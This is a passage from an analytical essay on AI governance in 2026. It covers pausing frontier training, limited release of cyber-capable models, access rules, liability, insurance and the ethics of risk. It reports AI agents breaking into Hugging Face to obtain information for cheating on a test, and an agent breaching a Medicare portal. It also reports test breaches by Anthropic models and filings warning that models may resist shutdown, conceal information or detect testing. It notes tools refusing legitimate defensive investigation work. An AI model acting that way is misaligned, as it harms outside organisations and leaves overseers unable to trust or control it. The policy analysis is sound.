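Recent events leave it unclear how much a company would lose by pausing for a long time. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for 11 days in September 2026 and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, so a company can hold back alone for a short time. KTVU later reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had announced a delay in training the company's latest model. Mowshowitz had promised to admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period to its own serious disadvantage. Whether this delay qualifies depends on how long it lasts and what rivals do in the meantime.

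### Pacing the frontier together

If no company wants to slow down alone, the obvious remedy is for companies to slow down together. Amodei proposed this on 12 September 2026 in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He set out three steps: independent evaluators working inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed only to the first, which it could do on its own.

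Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to match the commitment on evaluators, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Musk, who controls xAI, posted "Dario is right". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, however, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed to a delay Meta had chosen itself, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

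OpenAI followed up in November by making agreements with four outside organisations, and the voluntary White House Accord that six technology companies signed in late September also provides for outside auditors. Evaluators don't slow anyone down, but they could supply information that companies need to apply their competitor clauses. An organisation with access to several companies could confirm that a rival's safeguards were as good as the rival claimed, which would make it easier for Anthropic to honour its promise to match careful competitors. The evaluators' contracts would have to let them share that finding.

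Coordinating on pace is harder, partly because of antitrust law. The Sherman Act, the main American statute, forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. If five leading developers agreed to delay their next models for six months, they would limit what customers could buy, much as a cartel does by limiting output. Good intentions might not protect them. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the defence, holding that the association could not justify a restraint by claiming that competition itself was dangerous.

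Companies are freer to share safety research or develop common technical standards, and each may decide independently to slow down. Anthropic acts independently in its appendix, where it states what it will do if its rivals behave in certain ways, without asking them to agree to anything. But a rival can ignore the offer, and developers in other countries may not want to join.

A government could remove the antitrust obstacle by exempting safety agreements, or by ordering every developer to wait, which would require no agreement between them. The American government showed little interest in slowing the industry at the time. Less than three weeks after Amodei's essay, the Associated Press published *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026). An exemption would also carry risks, because companies allowed to discuss when to release their models could use the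 same meetings to keep prices high or shut out smaller competitors. Someone other than the companies would have to check that a pause served the people it was supposed to protect.

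## Limited release: who gets access first and who stays exposed

A company can give a model to a few chosen organisations instead of shelving it or selling it to everyone. Developers have used limited release mainly for models that are very good at finding flaws in software. A bank can repair a flaw the model finds, but a criminal can use the same flaw to break in. Limited release gives some defenders a head start, but the developer chooses which ones, and everyone else has to wait.

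### How Anthropic chose its partners

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to make generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven partners that would use the model to secure important software: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. All eleven are headquartered in the United States. More than 40 other organisations got access, but Anthropic did not name them. The only criterion it gave was that they build or maintain critical software.

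Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use of the model. After that, partners would pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) of input and $125 per million of output. They would share information with each other where they could, and Anthropic would report publicly within 90 days.

In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 new members in more than 15 countries, without naming either. The group included power, water and healthcare organisations, which the first round had mostly lacked. Each new member had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. For most of them, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

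That measure makes sense if the aim is to protect as many people as possible through a few partners, since a flaw in a popular operating system endangers everyone who uses it. But the health service of a country of five million people could never reach 100 million, however badly an attack hurt its patients, and neither could a city waterworks or most small firms. Anthropic did not call the figure a minimum, so a smaller body might still have been given access, but it could not tell whether it qualified because there was no published rule.

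Members outside the United States also depend on American policy. After the US government suspended Anthropic's most advanced models in June, Anthropic restored one of them, Mythos 5, for "a set of US organizations" once the government approved, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

### Ten thousand flaws and a shortage of people to fix them

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026) reports that the first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by 22 May. Cloudflare, which runs much of the internet's infrastructure, found 400 of them. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found with an older Claude model two versions earlier. Anthropic did not say how many of the 10,000 flaws the partners had fixed in total.

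Anthropic gave more precise figures for open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse and which volunteers often maintain. It scanned more than 1,000 of these projects itself, and the model flagged 6,202 flaws as serious. Human reviewers checked 1,752 of them and agreed that 1,094 were serious. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75, or 14%. The rate was lower for all severities combined. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, quoted Anthropic's figures as 1,596 reported and 97 patched, or 6%.

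The security expert Bruce Schneier found this suspicious. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, he called the project a "fantastic PR move", denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws, and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without details. Anthropic has a good reason to withhold some details, because describing an unpatched flaw helps attackers. The industry conventionally waits 90 days before disclosing a flaw, and much of that period still lay ahead in May. But Anthropic could have said how many flaws its partners had fixed without describing the flaws.

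The patch rate was also low because maintainers were already overloaded, a problem that time alone would not fix. Some asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average. Anthropic had committed $100 million to using the model and $4 million to donations for open-source security, but the shortage turned out to be of people who could check and repair code. In *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, Anthropic has since announced grants for patching.

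### One model with several levels of access

In September 2026, OpenAI, whose chief executive argues for broad access to AI, released GPT-6 Astra to ordinary customers with safeguards against hacking. It initially limited advanced cybersecurity work to "a small group of alpha testers", and did not name them or explain how it had picked them. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Other safeguards, such as monitoring, have to catch the attempts that Astra does not refuse.

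OpenAI planned to extend the advanced abilities to Daybreak Blue, the lower tier of its programme for vetted defenders, but had not done so by late 2026. According to OpenAI's guide to the programme, only members of the higher tier, Daybreak Red, get fewer refusals from Astra, and individuals can't apply for Red. A waterworks with Blue access can get more help from some weaker models, but it faces the same safeguards on Astra as any other customer. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders were already running into high refusal rates across frontier models.

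Money is less of an obstacle. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) promises $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support for water and power companies, local governments, small banks and nonprofits. Glasswing's first round mostly missed organisations like these. OpenAI would start in the United States and expand to partner countries later. However, a subsidy does not bring approval for Red, so a poor utility may get cheap access to Daybreak but not to Astra's strongest abilities.

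### How long the head start lasts

Restrictions on Mythos or Astra protect outsiders only until attackers can get the same abilities elsewhere, most likely from an open-weight model. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, compared open-weight and closed models in July 2026. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that two leading Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. The gap was 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a similar figure for the later GLM-5.3.

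An average gap does not predict when an open model will match a particular closed one. Still, it gives defenders a rough deadline. Suppose that outside the programme, half of the systems that are still vulnerable get fixed every six months. The share still exposed after *t* months is:

0.5^(*t*/6)

If a comparable open model arrives after six months, half of the outsiders' systems are still exposed. The six-month rate is an assumption, so the table also shows faster and slower rates.

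| Time to fix half of the remaining systems | Still exposed after 4 months | After 6 months | After 10 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 40% | 25% | 10% |
| 6 months | 63% | 50% | 31% |
| 12 months | 79% | 71% | 56% |

These figures assume that outsiders can start repairs on the day of the limited release, which is optimistic because a hospital can't install a patch until someone has written it. If patches take three months to arrive, the hospital has only three months to install them before the open model appears. At the six-month rate, 71% of systems are still exposed by then. Some systems, such as medical scanners whose makers no longer update them, will stay exposed for years.

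AISI has also tested what an attacker could do with a model like Astra. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra took over a well-protected simulated company network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A successful run typically cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 with GPT-6 Astra. The result does not show that the models could reliably break into a real company, because AISI had switched off their safeguards, the network had no human defenders, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting point than AISI intended. But anyone who runs an open-weight model can also get around its safeguards, and the cost would deter few criminals.

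### The benefits and the power of choosing

Limited release can protect people who have never heard of the model. When the Linux Foundation's developers repair a flaw in Linux, a hospital in Nairobi gets the repair as soon as it updates its servers. Outsiders would probably be worse off under either simple alternative. General release without strong safeguards would give attackers the model on the same day as defenders. Keeping the model inside the company would leave the flaws unrepaired, and the next developer's customers could then find them.

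Keeping the group small also lowers the risk that an attacker gains access. Suppose each member has a 0.1% chance over six months of letting an attacker use its access, through a stolen login or a dishonest employee. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one breach is about 5% with 50 members, 18% with 200 and 86% with 2,000. A developer can monitor members and cut off an attacker, which it could not do if the weights were stolen, but the attacker may have found some flaws by then.

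Vetting alone isn't enough. Anthropic expects hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers to need the most advanced cyber tools, and it can't monitor that many closely. Later in June, it released Fable 5, a public version of a Mythos-class model that passes some risky requests to a weaker model.

Until safeguards can reliably distinguish attack from defence, the developer has a lot of power over who is safe. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes the two companies as a new power centre because they help decide which defenders get the best tools. Glasswing's first partners include CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which compete with security firms that Anthropic left out. Early use of Mythos could help them improve their products before smaller rivals can. One partner bank used the model to help stop a fraudulent $1.5 million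 transfer, which benefited only the bank and its customer.

The choice of partners also affects the developer's own business. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to Anthropic's models through their cloud services, and any partner that comes to rely on Mythos is likely to become a paying customer. All three also maintain software that billions of people use, so these ties don't show that Anthropic picked them for commercial reasons. But without published criteria, a rejected competitor could not tell whether Anthropic considered its software less important or its business less valuable to Anthropic.

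### What a fair rule of access would contain

Anthropic has since made its rules much clearer. The October version of its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) has three tiers. Defense Access covers work such as responding to attacks and is open to individuals. Red Team Access is for organisations that test systems by breaking into them with the owner's permission. Specialized Access covers tests of critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers.

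The programme lists the evidence applicants need. A small testing firm without the usual accreditations can apply for Red Team Access if it has been registered for a year, publishes information about its services, employs two certified testers and shows recent work for a client. OpenAI's criteria are vaguer and include the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", which could favour almost any large firm. OpenAI does say that buying its products doesn't guarantee a place, and a fair rule should include the same condition.

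Criteria should also consider need. Anthropic's higher tiers require background checks, controlled devices and phishing-resistant logins, and an underfunded public hospital may have none of these. Lowering the requirements would make theft easier. A better solution is for an approved security firm to use the model on the hospital's behalf and hand over only the results. Anthropic allows this with separate approval, but someone would still have to pay the firm.

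Countries are harder to treat equally because Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access together with the US government. An Indian grid operator that wants to test its control systems therefore has to go through a review involving a foreign state. Existing Glasswing members move into this tier, while new applicants have to show what they can't do with Red Team Access.

Neither company promises in its guide to explain a refusal. Anthropic lets applicants try again after seven days, which helps a firm that knows what it got wrong. OpenAI has been stricter in at least one case. In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a thread on the company's forum, a security researcher complained that the system kept rejecting him after he had passed an identity check. Support staff replied that they could not explain the result and that the programme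 did not support retries or appeals. A wrongly rejected defender may therefore get neither an explanation nor an appeal, though one complaint can't show how often this happens. Under a fair rule, the company would tell applicants which criterion they had failed, without revealing how it detects impostors, and let someone who had not made the original decision review it. The review would have to be quick, because a two-month wait could use up half of a four-month head start.

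Members should also have a duty to share fixes. Glasswing asked partners to share information with each other "to the extent they're able", which leaves out non-members. A stronger rule would require members to report any flaw in shared software to its maintainers, help write the patch if the maintainers want help, and tell the public what to update once the patch is ready. Members could keep flaws in their own private systems confidential. This would help most outsiders more than a fairer application process, since few of them will ever apply.

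The developer has a conflict of interest in running such a system, because the applicants include its customers, suppliers and competitors. Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body with public and private members might eventually take over large cybersecurity projects like Glasswing. If that body also heard appeals and decided who got access, it could admit a competitor's security team or a foreign hospital without considering Anthropic's sales.

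## Who pays when outsiders are harmed

In the spring and summer of 2026, AI models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into the systems of at least five organisations during testing or internal use. The damage was small, but someone still had to investigate and pay for the response. *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* (Toh, 2026) argues that safeguards must cover risky uses "behind closed doors" as well as public releases.

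### Three cases from the victims' side

Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, and took information that would help them cheat on a test. According to Mint's *After rogue AI hack, Hugging Face CEO asks OpenAI for 'radical transparency'*, OpenAI first contacted the company about the attack on or around 20 July. By then, Hugging Face had detected and contained it without OpenAI's help.

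Hugging Face also had to investigate the attack. Jacobs (2026) reports in *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* that safeguards on other companies' commercial AI tools blocked them from processing the attackers' code because the tools could not distinguish an investigation from an attack. Hugging Face instead used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 to review more than 17,000 actions by the agents.

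Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI to publish the full record of what the agents had done and to commit $100 million in computing power to cyber defence. The computing power would have gone to Hugging Face's whole community of developers, so he was asking more for help to prevent the next attack than for compensation. OpenAI had agreed to neither request by 27 July, according to *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* (Constantin, 2026).

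The AI safety group LASST, rather than Hugging Face, sued OpenAI over its agents' alleged hack of Hugging Face (Sunil, 2026, *OpenAI sued over AI agents' alleged hack of Hugging Face*). LASST wants the court to stop OpenAI's agents from hacking again, and OpenAI says the suit is without merit (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). American courts generally require plaintiffs to have suffered some injury of their own, which could be a problem for LASST because it wasn't hacked. An order against future attacks also wouldn't compensate Hugging Face for its costs.

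The Australian government waited much longer for an explanation. On 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's universal health insurance scheme. The agent read internal files and settings, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patients' records.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes the company's response using emails tabled in parliament. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, but the company did not tell Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, until 10 September. It emailed an inbox meant for tip-offs from the public, where the message went unnoticed for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, had met OpenAI's Sam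 Altman about a week before the company notified the agency, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

Australian taxpayers paid for the response. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* describes a forensic investigation, a government task force and a plan to move the portal's data to a better-protected system. The government was partly responsible because the portal was old and nobody there had noticed the intrusion. OpenAI apologised and promised an Australian task force to help prevent future attacks, according to The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026). Police did not investigate because nobody had formally reported a crime.

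Less is known about the three organisations that Anthropic's models broke into. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) dates the earliest test to April, and Anthropic disclosed the breaches on 30 July, so a victim may have gone about three months without knowing the cause. It is not clear what the organisations lost, when Anthropic told each of them, or whether it compensated them. Eastern Eye's *Anthropic devoted 80 pages of its IPO filing to warning investors* reports that Anthropic later expanded its safety measures, which may protect other people but do not compensate the three organisations.

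Late notice can harm a victim more than the breach does. An organisation that doesn't know about an intrusion can't fix the weakness that allowed it, preserve evidence or claim compensation. According to CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*, OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament in October that notifying victims was at their discretion and that they would welcome a legal duty to do so. The government plans to introduce one.

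### What a victim has to prove

A victim who can't get compensation by agreement usually has to sue, most often for negligence. The victim must show that the developer owed them a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable company would have, and thereby caused the loss. Courts may also refuse to compensate a purely financial loss, such as a shop's lost sales when a cyberattack shuts down its bank.

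American judges sometimes decide what care was reasonable by comparing the cost of a precaution with the expected harm it would have prevented. Suppose a $1 billion safeguard would have halved a 1% chance of $500 billion in harm. It would have prevented $2.5 billion in expected harm, so a developer that left it out was negligent. The safeguard in the first section would have prevented the same expected harm but cost $3 billion. Under this test, a developer could leave it out without being negligent, and the victims of an attack would receive nothing.

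Negligence also requires the victim to identify a careless act. Jacobs reports that some security researchers blame the Hugging Face attack on a badly configured test environment, while Delangue calls it the first cyberattack by an autonomous agent. Courts often deal with carelessness of the first kind, such as a configuration mistake. If the agents instead did something nobody could reasonably have anticipated, OpenAI would have a better defence.

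Under product liability law, a manufacturer that sells a defective product may have to pay for injuries the product causes, including injuries to bystanders, even if the victim can't prove the manufacturer was careless. But when the defect is in the design, many American courts ask whether the manufacturer could reasonably have chosen a safer design, which is similar to the test for negligence.

How far software counts as a product is also unsettled in the United States. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed a product liability claim over a teenager's suicide to proceed against the chatbot company Character.AI. A new EU directive explicitly covers software put on the market after 9 December 2026, but only individuals can claim under it, so it would not help a company like Hugging Face. Product liability fits poorly in any country when a model harms someone during an internal test,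 because the developer has not sold the model.

When someone uses a model to commit a crime, a court may decide that the criminal's choice breaks the legal link between the developer and the victim, unless the developer could have foreseen the crime. Safety frameworks may help victims show that the crime was foreseeable, since they describe the kinds of misuse a company expects.

Even then, the victim has to show that the model made a difference. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing describes a Chinese state-sponsored group that manipulated its Claude Code tool in 2025 to try to break into about 30 targets, succeeding in a few cases. If one of those victims sued, Anthropic could argue that the hackers would otherwise have used a rival's model. This is the marginal risk argument again, and if every developer can make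 it, the victim may only have a claim against the hackers, who are probably out of reach.

Criminal law also offered little recourse in the Medicare case. HeadTopics reported that the agent had broken no current law, although some Australian experts wanted the government to prosecute OpenAI. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded".

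In November, the Australian government agreed to consider a "failure to prevent" offence, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). It would apply to a company that developed a harmful model and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the harm, so prosecutors would not have to prove that anyone at the company intended a break-in. But fines normally go to the state, as they do under California's Senate Bill 53 and EU law, so victims would still have to claim compensation separately.

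### A company can pay no more than it has

Even victims who win in court can collect only what the developer and its insurers are able to pay. Shareholders may lose everything they invested, but they don't have to cover the company's remaining debts.

Suppose, as in the first section, that a release carries a 1% chance of $500 billion in harm to outsiders. This time, all of its $10 billion in earnings go to the developer. The expected harm is $5 billion. If the developer can pay at most $50 billion before it goes bankrupt, its expected payment is:

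1% × $50 billion = $0.5 billion

Outsiders carry the other $4.5 billion, even if the courts rule in their favour every time.

The limit also affects whether the developer takes precautions. The $1 billion safeguard would prevent $2.5 billion in expected harm but reduce the developer's own expected payment by only $0.25 billion. A developer that had to pay for all the harm would save money by installing it, while one with $50 billion would lose money. The limit can also change whether the developer releases the model at all. If the model would earn only $4 billion, a developer expecting to pay the full $5 billion would cancel the release, but one expecting to pay $0.5 billion would still expect a profit of $3.5 billion.

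The $50 billion is hypothetical, and Anthropic's valuation doesn't show that it could pay far more. Eastern Eye reports that the company was seeking a valuation of more than $2 trillion, but a valuation isn't money it can spend, and its share price would probably collapse if it had just caused a catastrophe. Anthropic made an operating loss of about $8 billion in 2025 and has committed to spending about $518 billion on cloud services, computing and infrastructure. If it went bankrupt, its suppliers could compete with the victims for whatever was left, and lenders with a claim on particular assets would usually be paid first.

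### Strict liability and damages for near misses

*Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, proposes strict liability for developers of advanced AI. They would pay for the harm they cause even if they had taken reasonable care. American courts already apply this rule to unusually dangerous activities such as blasting with explosives.

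Weil favors strict liability because negligence cases tend to depend on whether the defendant failed to take a specific precaution. Nobody yet knows which precautions would make an advanced AI system safe, and a court is unlikely to ask whether the developer should have built or released the system at all. Strict liability leaves that decision to the developer but makes it pay for the harm its mistakes cause.

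Strict liability would not persuade even a developer with unlimited funds to install the $3 billion safeguard, because the safeguard prevents only $2.5 billion in expected harm. But the victims of an attack would be entitled to compensation, so strict liability can make a risk fairer even when it does not reduce it.

One objection to strict liability is that developers would pay for the harm they cause but collect only part of the benefit they create. A model that speeds up medical research may help millions of patients who never pay the developer, so the company might delay a release that would do more good than harm. Strict liability also has little effect on a company with few assets, so a developer could move a risky project to such a company.

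Weil proposes using punitive damages to address the problem of bankruptcy. Courts normally award them to punish malicious or reckless conduct, but he would also allow them without such conduct when a developer causes harm it can afford to pay for and the accident shows that it risked much greater harm. The developer would then pay for some of the catastrophic risk while it still had money.

In the example, the developer escapes $4.5 billion of the expected harm. Suppose there is also a 20% chance that the model causes a smaller accident, with $100 million in damage, that reveals the same danger. A court could make up the difference by adding this amount to the ordinary damages:

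$4.5 billion / 20% = $22.5 billion

The developer could pay punitive damages for the smaller accident, and the prospect of paying them would give it a reason to install the $1 billion safeguard, provided the safeguard also made that accident less likely. But the money would go to the victims of the smaller accident. If the catastrophe happened later, its victims would still have to rely on whatever the developer had left, unless the law put the punitive damages into a fund for them.

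The award would also be 225 times the actual damage. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court held that few punitive awards of ten times the compensation or more would be constitutional. A judge or jury would also have to estimate the chance of the catastrophe, which could be uncertain by a factor of thousands, as the biology example showed. They would probably find this harder than the developer's own specialists do.

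Very large awards could also discourage companies from looking for accidents. OpenAI found the Medicare breach by reviewing billions of its own past runs, and it might have been less eager to search if each discovery could cost it billions of dollars. The Australian proposals include some protection from penalties for companies that report promptly. Weil's scheme would need a similar discount, so that only companies that hide an accident or don't look for one pay the full award.

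### Insurance and a shared fund

Governments could require developers to buy insurance before they train or release a dangerous model. The insurer would have a reason to inspect the developer's safeguards and charge more for weak ones, so the developer would pay for some of the risk before any accident. If the developer in the example had $50 billion in insurance as well as its own $50 billion, the expected loss left to outsiders would fall from $4.5 billion to $4 billion.

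But insurers may not be willing or able to sell that much cover. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, Anthropic told investors that the entire insurance industry might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Car insurers can predict their yearly claims because they cover millions of mostly unrelated accidents, whereas AI insurers have little claims history and a single failure could produce claims from thousands of customers at once. Compulsory insurance is therefore more promising for harms the size of the 2026 breaches than for a pandemic.

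The United States faced a similar problem with nuclear power. Under the current version of the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, each operator buys private insurance for its plant. If an accident costs more than the insurance covers, the operators of all large reactors contribute to a shared fund. The two layers together provide about $16 billion, which is also the limit of the industry's liability. If damages exceeded that limit, Congress would decide whether and how to compensate the remaining victims.

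Suppose twelve AI developers had a similar arrangement. After one of them paid its own $50 billion, the other eleven would each contribute up to $10 billion. Together they would cover up to $160 billion of the $500 billion in harm. The table compares the expected costs, assuming the developer took reasonable care.

| Arrangement | Paid by developers and insurers | Left to outsiders or taxpayers |
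|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Nothing | $5 billion |
| Strict liability | $0.5 billion | $4.5 billion |
| Strict liability and $50 billion of insurance | $1 billion | $4 billion |
| Strict liability and a shared fund | $1.6 billion | $3.4 billion |

A shared fund would give developers a financial reason to watch each other's safety, because one company's carelessness could cost each of the others $10 billion. The competitor clauses in their frameworks, by contrast, can give a developer a reason to relax its own precautions when a rival is careless. However, careful companies would have to pay for careless ones, and large developers might welcome the scheme partly because small ones might be unable to join.

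The public backstop is the hardest part to justify. Victims would no longer depend on one company's solvency, but most of the taxpayers funding the backstop would be outsiders too. If the law also capped the industry's liability, as the nuclear scheme does, developers could keep the profits from a risk while the public covered the worst losses. A government that accepted this risk would have good reason to demand a fee or a say in the release. An American fund might also exclude foreign victims, such as the patients of an Australian hospital.

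### What investors learned about the risks

Anthropic warned potential investors at length about risks. *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) describes a prospectus that Reuters reviewed in September. About 80 of the 261 pages in its main body covered risks, compared with 48 on the business itself. The version Anthropic later filed publicly had 93 pages of risks.

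Anthropic warned that its models might resist shutdown or conceal information. It also said that a model may recognise when it is being tested, which limits how well the company can assess the model's safety. NDTV Profit reports that Anthropic called deciding whether a model is safe enough to release a judgement call, and could not guarantee that its safeguards would be adequate.

Investors can respond to these warnings by refusing to buy the shares, offering less for them or selling them later, and they can sue if the filing is misleading. The warnings also protect Anthropic, because shareholders can't easily claim that the company hid a risk it disclosed. Outsiders can read the same document, but they have no contract with Anthropic and can't opt out of the risk or charge for accepting it.

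The filing also treats harm to outsiders mainly as a threat to the company. Mint's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes a warning that inadequate safety measures could lead to accidents, regulation or reputational harm that "could adversely affect our business". Securities law requires this focus on shareholders' losses, so it does not mean Anthropic cares about nothing else. Outsiders could also use the filing in court as evidence that the company foresaw the kind of harm they suffered.

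Wang and Soni report that Anthropic called the returns on its safety investments unclear. Limited liability may be one reason, since most of a safeguard's benefit can go to people who own no shares in the company.

### Which companies acknowledge the risks they create

Most large companies disclose much less about AI than Anthropic did. In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) examined public documents from the world's 100 largest listed companies and another 100 chosen at random from the next 900. They used a language model to record whether each company acknowledged any of 24 AI risks, and human reviewers checked the results. They compared these results with a survey in which 272 experts judged how severe each risk was and who was responsible for addressing it.

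Of the 100 largest companies, 32% acknowledged no AI risk, as did an estimated 62% of the largest 1,000. The experts assigned the most responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. But companies in the roles the experts held most responsible for a risk were no more likely than others to acknowledge it.

Among developers of general-purpose AI, 85% acknowledged discrimination as a risk, while only 15% acknowledged misalignment, the risk that an AI system pursues aims its developers or users did not intend. Safety frameworks nearly reverse this emphasis, so a company's framework and its other public documents can give outsiders very different impressions of the harm the company might cause.

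We can infer little about OpenAI or Anthropic from these results because the researchers sampled only listed companies, using market values from December 2025, when neither was listed. A company may also manage a risk without mentioning it, or mention one and do nothing about it. The experts judged who should address each risk, not who should pay when something goes wrong.

Saeri and colleagues recommend that companies report on a standard set of AI risks, plus those specific to their industry and their role in developing or using AI. They also recommend that companies state which measures address each risk. As a precedent, they cite a British rule that required listed companies to report their greenhouse gas emissions. Those companies then cut emissions by about 8% relative to European peers. The effect might be weaker for AI, because a company can measure its emissions much more reliably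 than the chance that its model will harm an outsider.

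## What could make a private decision to impose risk legitimate

Compensation repays people after they are harmed, and most people who live with a risk never are. It also leaves open whether the developer had the right to impose the risk. Philosophers disagree about when one person may expose another to danger, and a simple case helps to compare their answers.

Suppose a company releases a model that is worth $100 to each of its 100 million users. It also puts a 1 in 10 million risk of death on each of a billion people who don't use it, perhaps because criminals will sometimes use it to attack hospitals. The users gain $10 billion, and the expected number of deaths among non-users is:

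1,000,000,000 × 1/10,000,000 = 100

At $10 million a life, which is in the range that American regulators use, those deaths cost $1 billion. The release produces a net gain of $9 billion, so it easily passes a cost-benefit analysis.

### Adding up gains and losses

*Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (Hansson, 2004) describes the dominant approach in risk analysis, under which a risk is acceptable if the total benefits outweigh the total harm, with each possible harm weighted by its probability. The approach works well for decisions that recur many times. If compulsory seat belts would cut a region's expected road deaths from 400 a year to 300, about 100 more people will survive each year, because chance evens out over so many accidents.

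A cost-benefit analysis puts the 100 expected deaths in the example at $1 billion, whether the risks to non-users are independent of each other or come from a single rare disaster that would kill all one billion of them. If the risks are independent, chance evens out and roughly 80 to 120 people will die. If they come from a single disaster, almost certainly nobody will die, but there is a 1 in 10 million chance that all one billion will.

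Adding up harms and benefits also leaves out who bears the harms. Hansson imagines a gas leak at a chemical factory. The manager can send in the only qualified repairman, who has a 90% chance of dying, or release the gas, which gives each of 10,000 neighbours a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying. Expected deaths are 0.9 in the first case and 10 in the second, so a manager who wants to minimise them has to send the repairman. Hansson thinks a rational person could refuse, because it would be unfair to put so much risk on one individual. In the AI example the risk is spread over many people, but it falls entirely on those who get none of the $10 billion.

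The $10 million figure has another problem, because economists often estimate the value of a life from the extra pay that workers accept for dangerous jobs. Those workers agreed to the risk and received the extra pay, whereas the non-users did neither.

Sam Altman also weighed total benefits against total harms in October 2026, when Politico asked where he disagreed with Anthropic's Dario Amodei. He said the world should "accept some bad things happening" in return for AI's benefits and for people "having the agency". According to The Business Times' *'Should accept some bad things happening'*, he would not give up those benefits even for a guarantee of no major hacks, scams or other misuse, because he expected people to do "orders of magnitude" more good than harm.

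That report left out an important exception. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"*, reports that Altman did not think the world should accept the worst risks, such as a serious loss of control to AI. Digital Trends' *OpenAI CEO says AI will cause some bad things* quotes him as ruling out "the really catastrophic risks". He was also arguing against letting a single laboratory keep the technology and hand out the benefits, which he called "a completely unacceptable trade-off". An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company's proposed rules would apply only to frontier models.

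Altman was therefore defending the acceptance of ordinary misuse, not catastrophe, and simply adding up benefits and harms would not produce that exception. Since nobody can prevent every scam, the practical choice is how many to prevent and what to give up to prevent them, which the size of the total benefit doesn't settle. The agency also belongs mostly to users, and a pensioner who loses her savings to AI-assisted fraud didn't choose the risk. If the benefits are orders of magnitude larger than the harm, there should be plenty of money to repay her.

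### Asking everyone for consent

The most direct way to respect the non-users would be to ask for their consent. If even one in a million refused, the company would face 1,000 vetoes. Hansson explains that a rule of actual consent would let anyone stop a neighbour from driving or heating a house with coal, creating "a society of stalemates". Often every option carries some risk. Keeping the model off the market might leave hospitals with software flaws that it would have found, so their patients could object to the delay.

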